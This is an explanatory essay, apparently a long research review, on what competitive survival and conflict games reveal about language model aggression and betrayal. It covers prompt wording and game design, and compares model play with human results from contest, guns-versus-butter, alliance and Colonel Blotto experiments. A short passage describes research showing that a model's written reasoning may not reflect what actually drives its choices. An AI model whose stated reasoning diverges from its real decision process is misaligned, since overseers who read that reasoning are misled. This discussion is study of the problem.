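# What competitive survival games reveal about language model aggression and betrayal

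## What the games measure and three explanations for what they show

In competitive survival games, language models (programs that write text in reply to text) play against one another under rules that let them attack, eliminate or deceive other players. Researchers in AI safety, economics and political science run these experiments to see how models act when their interests conflict. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of games that ended in war or the share of promises that a model broke, and it may reflect more than the model itself.

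*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that step. In each period of its game, two players run on the same model choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Anthropic's Sonnet started no wars in 20 games when the prompt gave the number of periods as unknown, but all 20 games ended in war when the prompt gave the number as exactly ten. Games in both versions lasted at most ten periods, so the only difference was what the prompt said about their length. Sonnet would therefore look peaceful or belligerent depending on which version was used to judge it.

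### How a language model becomes a player

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the researcher's program has to describe the whole game each time it requests a move. Chupilkin's prompt describes the two actions, ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst, gives the current period and includes the player's own record of past moves and reasoning. The model returns an action, a message and its private reasoning. The program collects both players' replies, works out the result and writes the next prompt.

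Researchers fill in this scheme differently, and some of the differences could easily change the result. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, explicitly told their players to maximise total score, so a model that exploits its opponent is at least partly following an instruction. Chupilkin's prompt sets no goal, although labelling outcomes "best" and "worst" comes close to setting one. The names of the actions matter too. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, replaced them with neutral letters such as J and F and shuffled the letters from trial to trial so that models could not react to a loaded word, whereas Chupilkin's models chose between ATTACK and DO_NOTHING.

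Models pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an attack on one run and restraint on the next. Researchers therefore repeat each condition and report frequencies. Chupilkin's 20 games per model and condition are enough to distinguish 0 percent from 100 percent, but they leave smaller differences uncertain. A model that went to war in 14 percent of games would still have no wars in 20 games about one time in twenty. A game also counts as a war if either player attacks in any period, so if each player had only a 10 percent chance of attacking per period, about 88 percent of ten-period games would count as wars. Running the same prompt more times reduces the uncertainty about that prompt, but doesn't show what would happen with a different wording.

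### What the written reasoning can and cannot show

Many of these experiments record models' explanations of their moves, and these explanations are real evidence. In Chupilkin's ten-period games, models reasoned backwards from the last period in 27.3 percent of their private entries, compared with 1.2 percent when the length was unknown, so their explanations changed along with their behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and argue that the reasoning is part of how the models decide, because memorised strategies help little against unfamiliar opponents and an uncertain ending.

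That is a fair argument against pure recitation, but it does not show that the stated reasons determined the move. Chupilkin's prompt lists the action field before the reasoning field, so a model that fills them in that order chooses its action before writing any reasons, unless it has already deliberated in hidden reasoning.

Experiments that look inside models or alter their reasoning show that the written reasoning can influence a decision, but can also continue after the model has settled on one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from the numbers it computes while writing. On easy recall questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start, while the model was still writing out its deliberation. On hard science questions, the text matched the internal state more closely.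 These were exam questions, but a game with two actions and four outcomes is probably closer to the easy ones. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that when researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the action followed the transplanted text.

Games add a further complication, because a good move depends on what the other player will do. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what models stated about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or private card, with what probes could recover from inside the models. The stated beliefs were usually less accurate. In repeated two-action games, acting on the recovered belief would have scored higher than the model's actual play about 95 percent of the time. A model may therefore write that it expects an attack, carry internal information that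 points to peace, and act in line with neither. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson to point out that people also give plausible reasons that did not drive their choices. It is safest to treat a model's stated reasons as one more output and compare them across conditions, as Chupilkin does.

### Equilibrium, horizon and cheap talk

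Whether an attack is surprising depends on what the rules reward. The standard tool for analyzing this is the *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros use the following payoffs, as does Affonso, with your points listed first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
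|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defection is better either way, so the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, which earns each player 1 point even though mutual cooperation would earn them 3 each. The outcomes in Chupilkin's game rank in the same order, with "attack" in place of "defect".

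Repetition changes this, by an amount that depends on the *horizon*, meaning how many rounds the game lasts and whether the players know it. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the game has a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. If the game ends after each round with probability *p*, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average, and steady cooperation is worth 3/*p*. Defecting at once is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p* on average. Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is 50 percent or less. Leaving aside the tournaments' cap of 30 rounds, two selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation in equilibrium at 10 or 25 percent but not at 75 percent. A player could cooperate in the long games and defect in the short ones without any change in character.

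When the players know which round is the last, *backward induction* implies that selfish players will defect in every round. In the last round, nobody can punish a defection, so they defect. In the round before it, they then have no future cooperation to protect, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

In Chupilkin's ten-period game, the first step of this reasoning is enough to show that two selfish players will always end up at war, because both will attack in period ten if they are still at peace. Extending the reasoning back to period one requires more than a ranking of outcomes, because an attack also ends the game and forfeits any payoffs from later periods.

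*Cheap talk* means messages that bind no one and don't directly change any player's payoffs. In one version of Chupilkin's game, a player can publicly pledge restraint and attack in the same period. The pledge may still change what the other player expects.

### Aggression, betrayal and over-investment

Reports on these games tend to use "aggressive" for several kinds of conduct that need to be measured separately. Here, *aggression* means choosing an action that harms or removes another player when a less harmful one is available. Researchers measure it by counting harmful choices among the decisions that offered a less harmful alternative. If a game requires everyone to vote somebody out each round, its many eliminations don't count as aggression unless a player could have chosen a less harmful option.

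*Betrayal* means acting against a player after promising, or agreeing, to support or spare them. Measuring it requires a record of promises as well as moves, and the rate is most naturally calculated per promise. Defection in a silent prisoner's dilemma is aggression because it lowers the other player's score, but it cannot be betrayal because nobody has promised anything. In one of Chupilkin's games with messages, a player run on OpenAI's GPT-5 answered an offer of peace by announcing that it was attacking now, which was also aggression but broke no promise.

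*Over-investment in fighting* means spending more in a contest than the equilibrium amount for players who care only about their own expected payoff. A contest is a game in which players spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and do not get the spending back. The equilibrium amount may itself be high, and people in laboratory contests commonly spend more than that, so heavy spending by a model is weak evidence of anything until someone compares it with both the calculated equilibrium and typical human spending.

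### Three explanations and how to test them

A model that attacks often may have a *disposition* to attack, meaning a tendency that persists across wordings and across games with similar incentives. The attacks may instead be a *prompt artifact*, meaning they disappear or reverse when the wording changes but the rules and payoffs stay the same. Or they may be a *design effect*, meaning the rules reward or force attacks, so most players would attack.

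Running different models through the same game tests whether behavior comes from a model's disposition. Affonso ran 25 models through the same 38 games, and rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rules were the same for every model, so they cannot explain a gap that large, though differences in opponents might explain some of it. The most capable models played only against scripted strategies, with one trial per pairing, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection, so its average depends heavily on its opponents' moves. GPT-5 Nano's average does not, since it cooperated only 2.1 percent of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. The difference between the two models therefore looks genuine.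 Affonso also planned variants with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale, so the other half of the definition, that a disposition holds across wordings, remains untested.

To test whether a result is a prompt artifact, researchers can change the wording and keep the rules. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks, all with the same payoffs. They fitted a simple formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs in some versions, then compared it, on a version it had not been fitted to, with a formula fitted directly to that version. The discrepancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.525 for games of trust and of sharing money. Most of the models were small or old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to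 current ones. The pattern is still a concern for research on aggression and betrayal, because wording mattered most where the task invited thoughts about fairness and cooperation. The letters used to label actions can also matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that, in a simulated race to develop AI, changes of context shifted a model's choices when the letter P stood for the safe action but had no effect when Q did.

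Chupilkin objects that there is no definable population of all possible prompts to sample from, and that a small rewording may turn the game into a different one. The second point is right, so a rewording test needs a check that the payoffs and the players' information have stayed the same. But the test doesn't need a definable population of prompts, because forty versions can show that a result depends on a particular wording without covering every possible wording.

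We can test for a design effect by changing the rules and keeping the model, as in the contrast between unknown length and ten periods. Although only the prompt differed, the game changed too, because what players know about the horizon affects which strategies are in equilibrium. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, made the comparison on a larger scale, using four models and 144 two-player games to predict whether a model would take the action that game theory recommends. Starting from the model's identity, adding the structure of the game improved the prediction most, while adding the prompt's instruction, such as to avoid risk or to dislike inequality, helped only modestly. This supports taking the rules seriously, with two reservations. The recommended action is computed from the game's structure, which gives structure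 an advantage as a predictor. An average can also hide strong effects. In the 17 games where the instruction to dislike inequality pointed to a clear choice, it moved the choice rate by 64 percentage points.

The explanations can combine, and they seem to in Chupilkin's experiment. All four models he tested went to war in every game with a stated length of ten periods, so those games cannot be used to distinguish peaceful models from warlike ones. When the length was unknown, both peace and war could be in equilibrium, and the models differed widely, with Sonnet at the peaceful end. The most natural reading is that Sonnet tends towards restraint when the rules allow it. Each condition had only one prompt, so it is unknown how much this tendency depends on the wording. A known ending does not always remove the tendency, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 58.9 percent of the time in the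 final round of Affonso's games, which had a stated length of ten rounds. The opponents, the action names and perhaps the version of Sonnet differed between the two studies, and any of these could explain the different results.

Comparing a model with people who play the same game, or one with the same incentives, helps to separate the explanations. If people attack as often as the model does under the same rules, the rules are probably enough to explain the attacks. Affonso cites average cooperation of about 37 percent for people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, and 10 to 20 percent in the last round of games with a known end. GPT-5 Nano is unusually uncooperative by comparison, and Sonnet 4.6 is unusually cooperative. The figures also show that selfish equilibrium play describes people only roughly. However, models learn from human writing, so a match between model and human behavior may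 reflect imitation as well as incentives.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games. It found no published comparison for two kinds of contest: all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays, and Tullock contests, where a player's chance of winning depends on their share of the total spending. Anyone judging a model's spending on a fight therefore has to start with the experiments on people.

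## How people behave in contest and conflict experiments

Many of the experiments on people use a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. It works like a raffle, in which each player buys tickets and one ticket wins the prize. Economists apply it to lobbying, research races and war, where the losers cannot recover what they spent.

### The Tullock contest

If you spend *x* and the other players together spend *Y*, your chance of winning a prize worth *V* is your share of the total, *x*/(*x* + *Y*). Your expected payoff is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

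Spending one more point raises your chance of winning by about *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)². This is worthwhile as long as that increase, multiplied by *V*, exceeds one point, so at your best level of spending, *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² equals 1. In equilibrium, *n* identical players all spend the same amount, so *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. Substituting these gives *x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². Sheremeta (2013) points out in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* that this is the only equilibrium for players who care only about money and are indifferent to risk.

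With two purely selfish players and a prize of 100, each player spends 25, wins half the time and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. Together they spend half the value of the prize. If both spent almost nothing, each would still win half the time and expect to gain nearly 50.

People usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. In the first laboratory test, in 1989, Millner and Pratt paired subjects to compete for 8 dollars. The equilibrium was 2 dollars each, and average spending was significantly higher. Sheremeta's review covers 30 such experiments, and spending was statistically significantly above equilibrium in 28 of them. The excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent, with a median of 72 percent. In the example with a prize of 100, the median would mean that each player spends 43, for an expected payoff of only 7.

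However, the 72 percent comes from experiments with different numbers of players, and over-investment rises with that number. Sheremeta's statistical model predicts a rate of only about 22 percent for two players who meet new opponents each round and have a budget equal to the prize. Results from two-player experiments vary. Sheremeta reports a rate of 30 percent from Lim and colleagues, while *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) found 50 percent among 24 strangers paired against each other for a prize of 450 tokens.

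| Two players, prize of 100 | Spending each | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend almost nothing | about 0 | about 50 |
| Equilibrium | 25 | 25 |
| 22 percent above equilibrium | 30.5 | 19.5 |
| 50 percent above equilibrium | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 72 percent above equilibrium | 43 | 7 |

Using 72 percent as the human baseline for a two-player contest between language models would probably make the models look too restrained. Some people also consistently spend several times as much as others in the same role, and the same person's spending often changes sharply from round to round. A fair comparison therefore needs the spread of human choices as well as the mean.

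### Why people over-invest

One explanation for over-investment is that people make mistakes. Someone who picks an amount at random between zero and their whole budget will spend half the budget on average, so confusion will look like over-investment if the equilibrium amount is less than half. Economists model this with *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones and expect their opponents to do the same.

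Sheremeta tested the idea by changing the budget. Four players competed for 120 points, so the equilibrium was to spend 22.5 each. People spent an average of 29.3 with a budget of 60 and 21.0 with a budget of 40, close to the 30 and 20 expected from random choice. Both budgets were well above the equilibrium, so a selfish player who made no mistakes would have spent the same in each case. The two experiments in the review that found no significant over-investment also had tight limits on spending.

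Over-investment also grows with the number of players. Lim and colleagues found that people spent 30 percent more than the equilibrium amount with two players, 61 percent more with four and 230 percent more with nine. The equilibrium amount per person falls as rivals are added, but the formula for it implies that each person spent roughly 30 percent of the prize in all three cases. Nine players together therefore spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

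These mistakes reduce your expected payoff only a little and are hard to notice. If your opponent spends 25 and you spend 43, your expected payoff is about 20 instead of 25, and you only see whether you won each round. When Chowdhury and colleagues divided the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a single winner, people spent closer to the equilibrium amount. That supports the view that people overspend by mistake, although sharing the prize also removes any pleasure in winning.

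Wrong guesses about the opponent are a less likely cause. In the two-player example, the best reply to an opponent who spends 43 is about 23, and no belief about the opponent justifies spending more than 25. Sheremeta uses this argument to dismiss mistaken beliefs in general, which is slightly too strong, because in the four-player contest for 120 points, someone who expected the other three to spend only 30 in total should spend 30 rather than 22.5. But the others spent far more than that, and experience should have corrected the belief. People also over-invest when they can see the opponent's spending before choosing their own.

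Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a four-player contest for 120 points, Sheremeta asked the same subjects to bid again, telling them the prize was worth nothing and they would still have to pay their bids. More than 40 percent bid above zero. Subjects who bid more for the worthless prize had also tended to bid more for the real one, with a modest rank correlation of 0.31.

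If winning feels as good as an extra *w* points, players behave as if the prize were *V* + *w*. To explain spending of 43 in the two-player example, *w* would have to be 72, almost three-quarters of the prize. Over-investment of 30 percent would require a *w* of 30, which is more believable. The bids for a worthless prize could also have other explanations. Subjects may have bid because the experimenter asked them to, and people who misunderstood the paid contest may have misunderstood this one too.

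Joy of winning does not fit the budget experiment very well either. To explain average spending of 29.3 under the larger budget, winning would have to be worth about 36 points on top of the 120-point prize. Players with that motive would still want to spend about 29 out of a budget of 40, but actual spending averaged 21. The smaller budget prevented the keenest players from spending more than 40, which could account for some of the drop.

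People may also care about doing better than their opponent. Suppose each of two players values their own payoff plus *s* times the amount by which it exceeds the other's. Each player's equilibrium spending on a prize of 100 is then 25 × (1 + 2*s*)/(1 + *s*), which is 37.5 when *s* is 1. As *s* grows, each player's spending approaches 50, so their combined spending approaches the full value of the prize. In an experiment that Sheremeta describes, Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 percent of their subjects sought a higher payoff than others and 51 percent got some pleasure from winning.

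Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that caring only about the difference in points also turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one, because one player's relative gain is the other's relative loss. Peace at 50 points each is then no better than mutual ruin at zero. A game that rewards only the last survivor builds this motive into its rules. Spending that looks excessive for a player trying to earn points may therefore be in equilibrium for a player trying to outlast everyone else, in which case it would be an effect of the game's design.

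The budget could affect spending for reasons other than mistakes. Price and Sheremeta found that people spent less when they had earned their budget than when the experimenter had given it to them, and less when they received it in small portions than as a lump sum. The effect of budget size is less certain. A later comment on Sheremeta's review, also titled *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*, reanalysed the same data with a different statistical model. It found support both for spending that rises with the budget and then levels off, as the model of mistakes predicts, and for spending that rises and eventually falls.

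Some other explanations can be ruled out, at least for two players. The tendency to underestimate large probabilities should reduce spending in the two-player example to about 13, because a 50 percent chance of winning feels smaller than it is. Aversion to risk or losses also generally reduces spending. Among the remaining explanations, joy of winning and concern for relative payoffs help to explain why some people spend so much more than others, but mistakes have the best support because they correctly predict what happens when the budget changes. A researcher who gives players a budget many times the size of the prize may therefore be causing some of the over-investment that the experiment reports.

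### Guns versus butter

In a Tullock contest, the prize exists whatever the players do, but in the *guns-versus-butter* game, players have to produce what they fight over. Each player divides their resources between production and arms, then takes a share of the total output in proportion to their arms.

Suppose two players have 100 each, and you put *g* into arms while the other player puts in *h*. Total output is 200 − *g* − *h*, and your share of it is *g*/(*g* + *h*), so you receive 200*g*/(*g* + *h*) − *g*. This is the same as the payoff in a Tullock contest for a prize of 200. In equilibrium, each player puts 50 into arms and ends up with 50, compared with 100 if neither had armed. Both players staying unarmed is not an equilibrium, because either one could take all the output by putting a single unit into arms.

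If one player in this game starts with 140 and the other with 60, the total is still 200, and each still puts 50 into arms. The richer player gives up about a third of their resources and the poorer one more than four-fifths, yet both finish with 50. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) explains that a poorer side has good reason to fight harder, and that the richer side improves its relative position only when an advantage in arms is decisive enough. A poor player who arms heavily may therefore just be responding to the incentives.

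Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, tested a model of this kind in 24 experiments with 279 people. The subjects' choices were much closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome that would have produced the most income for the group. Where they departed from equilibrium, they leaned towards cooperation, especially when people kept the same partner. By the sixteenth round, choices were further from equilibrium than they had been over the experiment as a whole, which suggests that some pairs were learning to cooperate.

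People tend to fight more than the equilibrium predicts in Tullock contests and slightly less in this game, although the incentives are closely related. A general human taste for fighting would not easily explain both results. One possible reason for the difference is that confusion would not push arming up in this game. In the simple version, where each player has 100, a player who chose at random would put 50 into arms on average, which is exactly the equilibrium amount. Sharing may also matter, because players here divide the output instead of competing to be the only winner. Proportional sharing also brought spending closer to equilibrium in Chowdhury's experiment.

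Repetition can either reduce or increase fighting in these games, depending on what winning a fight achieves. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues extended the guns-versus-butter game and found that people who met repeatedly put considerably less into fighting, because some groups avoided it altogether. Many of these groups did so only after heavy fighting at the start, and players had to send a costly signal before they could reach peace. In games without repeated meetings, letting defeated players destroy resources could also reduce fighting, presumably because it left less for the winner to take.

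McBride and Skaperdas (2009) argue that a long future makes war more likely when victory eliminates the rival for good, and their experiment largely confirmed this. Elimination takes away the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a long prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that an armed peace gives each player 40 points per round, while a war takes 60 points from each player once and gives the winner 100 points in every round and the loser none. In an evenly matched war, each player can expect 50 points per round, minus the one-time loss of 60. War is then the better choice if the game lasts more than six rounds.

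In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues predict that people will cooperate more when heavier arms make any later conflict more damaging to both sides.

### Allies and the spoils of victory

Survival games often let players team up against a common enemy and then leave them to deal with one another. *Brothers in arms*, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, studied this situation in a Munich laboratory. Two allies faced a lone opponent in a Tullock contest for 450 tokens, with the allies' spending added together. In one version, allies who won split the prize equally. In another, they had to compete against each other for all of it in a second contest.

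Each ally would receive only half the prize and benefits from the other's spending, so theory predicts that selfish allies will together spend 50 tokens against their opponent's 100. If the allies expect to fight each other afterwards, victory is worth even less to them, and the prediction falls to 18 tokens for the allies and 72 for the opponent.

The findings changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier one, Ke and colleagues reported that the two allies together spent about as much as their opponent, whether or not they would have to fight each other afterward. When former allies did fight each other, they fought about as hard as strangers, though this comparison was imprecise (the estimated difference was 8 tokens, with a standard error of 19). In the published version, Ke and colleagues concluded that former allies fight "even more vigorously" than strangers and that expecting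 this fight weakens the alliance. The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012) reports that the allies together spent only half as much as their opponent, even when they were going to share the prize peacefully.

Neither version found that winning together made people gentler with each other. In the earlier version, 38 percent of former allies said afterwards that they had tried to keep spending low to benefit both players, compared with 17 percent of strangers, but the two groups spent about the same on average.

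These allies had no choice about fighting, but Ke, Konrad and Morath gave allies a choice in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013). The 282 subjects played 24 rounds, with new partners and opponents drawn each round from a small group. After a victory, each ally voted either to split the 450 tokens or to compete for all of them. They split the tokens if both voted to. If only one voted to compete, the contest went ahead nine times out of ten.

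Allies could expect to earn more by splitting the prize equally than by fighting over it. An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens. In a contest, each would spend 112.5 tokens in equilibrium and have an expected payoff of 112.5. Former allies who fought spent 165 on average, which reduced their expected payoff to 60. The experiment also tested a 70-30 split and two versions in which allies had to declare before the first battle whether they intended to split or compete.

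| Terms of the peaceful split | Players who voted to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70 to 30 | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal, with a private declaration | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal, with a public declaration | 14.4% | 25.4% |

When the split was equal, about one player in seven voted to fight. One hostile vote was usually enough to start a fight, so roughly a quarter of winning alliances ended in one. Reporting only the second figure would considerably overstate how aggressive individual players were.

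The terms of the split had the largest effect on whether players voted to fight. Players who stood to receive 30 percent were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than players who were offered an equal share, while those who stood to receive 70 percent were 11 points less likely. The disadvantaged player was giving up a guaranteed 135 tokens for a contest worth 60 on average. This choice is hard to explain as a desire for money, but it fits a concern with relative payoffs, since a contest gives both players the same chance. The prospect of a later fight also appears to have weakened the alliance earlier, as alliances beat the lone opponent 48 percent of the time under the equal split and 42 percent under the unequal one.

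Alliances were also more likely to break up when one member had spent much more than the other in the first battle, and the former allies then spent more fighting each other. Each additional token of difference between their contributions to the first battle was associated with about a third of a token more spending per player in the fight that followed.

Almost 89 percent of players publicly declared that they would split the prize, but alliances broke up about as often as when nobody had declared anything. A vote to fight is betrayal, rather than only aggression, if the player had publicly declared that they would split. A slightly larger share of players voted to fight than had publicly announced it, which suggests that at least a few broke their word.

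People behave differently when they choose their allies. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, had three players compete for 450 tokens and let two of them join forces if they wished. The choice should not matter to selfish players, because the two can expect the same combined payoff either way. But voluntary alliances spent significantly more on the contest than alliances imposed by the researchers. Players who tended to spend heavily preferred to stand alone, perhaps because they expected to be exploited. Those whom the researchers put into an alliance anyway spent even more, and their partners spent less.

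Contests between larger groups can be even more wasteful, although in theory group members should limit the fighting by holding back and letting others pay. Sheremeta lists a 2010 experiment on group conflict by Abbink and colleagues among those in which the average subject lost money. But in an experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang, teams whose members could talk to one another spent somewhat less than single players, though still more than the equilibrium amount.

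### What makes people fight more or less

Communication between opponents can almost eliminate fighting. Cason and colleagues found that when two contestants, or two competing groups, could talk to each other, they usually agreed to spend close to nothing. Public declarations failed in the alliance experiment, but players there had to choose between two declarations, and most allies were already willing to share, so there was less room for improvement. Letting players work out an agreement may therefore matter more than giving them a way to send messages.

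People also take other ways out of a contest when the rules provide them. Kimbrough and Sheremeta let one player offer the other a payment to avoid fighting, and subjects learned to avoid contests even though the deal was not binding. In related experiments, players often agreed to toss a coin instead, even when one of them was stronger or the result was not binding. Contestants also spent less when they were shown photographs of one another.

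The effect of unequal strength depends on how the players bargain. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that unequal strength did not affect the likelihood of conflict when players responded to a fixed proposal from outside. When players made their own demands, conflict was more likely between unequal opponents, because each side was less certain what the other would ask for.

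Before treating a model's attacks or spending as a disposition, we can check the game for features that change how people behave.

| Feature of the game | Effect on people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large budget compared with the prize | More spending, at least up to a point | Sheremeta |
| More contestants | Spending rises further above equilibrium | Sheremeta |
| Prize shared in proportion to spending | Less over-investment | Sheremeta |
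| Opponents can talk freely | Much less fighting | Sheremeta |
| Side payments or a coin toss available | Some players avoid the contest | Sheremeta |
| Same players meet repeatedly | Less fighting, often after a violent start | Lacomba and colleagues |
| Victory removes the rival permanently | A longer future makes fighting more likely | McBride and Skaperdas |
| Unequal division of the spoils | Former allies fight more often | Ke and colleagues |
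| One-line, non-binding pledges | Little or no effect | Ke and colleagues |
| Alliances formed by choice | Allies put more into the joint fight | Herbst and colleagues |
| Unequal strength when players set their own demands | More conflict | Herbst and colleagues |

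## Colonel Blotto, and whether language models overspend on fighting

People usually spend more than the equilibrium amount in a Tullock contest, but nobody seems to have run people and language models through the same contest to see whether models overspend too. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a May 2026 review, found no such comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. The review was the work of one independent researcher, Po Han Teo, and could have missed a study, but none appears to have come out since. Teo's next experiment, reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), didn't make the comparison either, because it tested a number-guessing game and a game in which players contribute to a shared pot.

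Teo expects models to spend roughly the equilibrium amount in a contest, because a model can recall the textbook solution without making the mistakes people make. The shared-pot game gives some reason to doubt this. Its textbook solution, that a selfish player contributes nothing, is equally well known. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back, but the models, which were small, fairly old ones from the Qwen 2.5 family, kept their contributions steady or raised them over ten rounds.

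### Dividing a fixed force

Researchers have compared people and models directly in *Colonel Blotto*, a game that the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed number of units among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more units to a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. *Skill Issue* (2026), which examines whether models' skills carry over from one language to another, uses a version with 20 units and three battlefields. Here are three ways to divide the units.

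| Units sent to A, B and C | Beats | By winning |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | A and B |
| 10, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 2 | A and C |
| 7, 7, 6 | 10, 5, 5 | B and C |

Each plan beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, as in rock, paper, scissors. Since no plan is safe against both of the others, players in equilibrium have to randomise. Doing well against real opponents depends on guessing which plans they tend to choose.

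### People against models

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) organised three tournaments of a larger version of the game, presented as an election. Each entrant divided up to 100 campaign trips among nine states. Every entry then played every other once, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

The first tournament had 205 entries, all from people. The second had 207 entries from people and one from each of several popular models. The third matched 207 entries from people with 207 from 26 models, ranging from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 down to small open models.

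People took the top ten places in all three tournaments. In the third, the winner scored 357 of a possible 413 points, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 294 over its nine entries.

| Third tournament | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average points, out of 413 | 238 | 175 |
| Average states won per match, out of 9 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| More than 11 trips to exactly five states | 48.3% | 18.8% |
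| More than 11 trips to only one state | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| Allocations to a state ending in the digit 1 | 18.5% | 42.9% |

The average points in the table follow from the scores that Dagaev and colleagues published for each model. The title *Not Yet* is a little unfair to the best models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 all beat the average person. The small Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 67 points, which helped lower the models' average. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

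The most successful people concentrated on five states, the smallest possible majority, and assigned a few trips to each of the others, since a few trips can win a state that an opponent has abandoned. The winner of the first tournament assigned 21 trips to each of two states, 17 to a third, 13 to each of two more, and between three and five to each of the remaining four. Among the people, entries with five strong states scored 34 to 44 points more than nearly equal splits, after adjusting for age, education and other background differences.

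Models were much more likely than people to split their trips almost equally, and their allocations bunched around 10 to 12 trips per state. The reply format may have contributed to this, because the prompt required the nine numbers before the explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning had to choose its allocation before working anything out. The people were also probably better than average at this kind of problem. They had volunteered in response to announcements on YouTube and the researchers' social networks, and more than half had a background in mathematics, computing or natural science.

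People changed their play only slightly when models joined in. The share of people who chose five strong states fell from 54.6 percent in the first tournament to 50.2 percent in the second and 48.3 percent in the third. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that people treated the models much like human opponents. But five strong states was the most successful pattern in all three tournaments, so most people had little reason to change. People also entered all three plans on one form, before seeing any results.

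### Why Blotto cannot reveal over-investment

Colonel Blotto tests where players fight, but it doesn't measure how much they are willing to spend on fighting. In the version from *Skill Issue*, players must deploy exactly 20 units. Dagaev and colleagues allowed entrants to use fewer than 100 trips, but an unused trip was worth nothing, so holding some back could never help, and using all 100 isn't evidence of an appetite for fighting. In a Tullock contest, players keep whatever they don't spend, so it is possible to spend too much.

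Some models apparently did leave trips unused. In the third tournament, 27 percent of the model entries fit none of the published categories, which cover entries with more than 11 trips in anywhere from one to eight states. These entries must have sent at most 11 trips to each of the nine states, or 99 in total. The likeliest plan is an equal split of 11 trips per state, which leaves one trip unused because of rounding rather than restraint. Similarly, the entries that Dagaev and colleagues disqualified for using more than 100 trips broke the rules of the game, but they were not over-investing.

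Blotto could measure over-investment if troops cost something. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) recounts that Roberson and Kvasov analysed such a version in 2010. A researcher could give that version to models and compare the total force they deployed with the equilibrium amount.

### Games in which fighting costs something

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had models play a game close to a Tullock contest, which they describe as bidding for network capacity. Each player pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of all the bids, so its profit follows the same formula as the expected payoff in a Tullock contest. With two players and a resource worth 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5.

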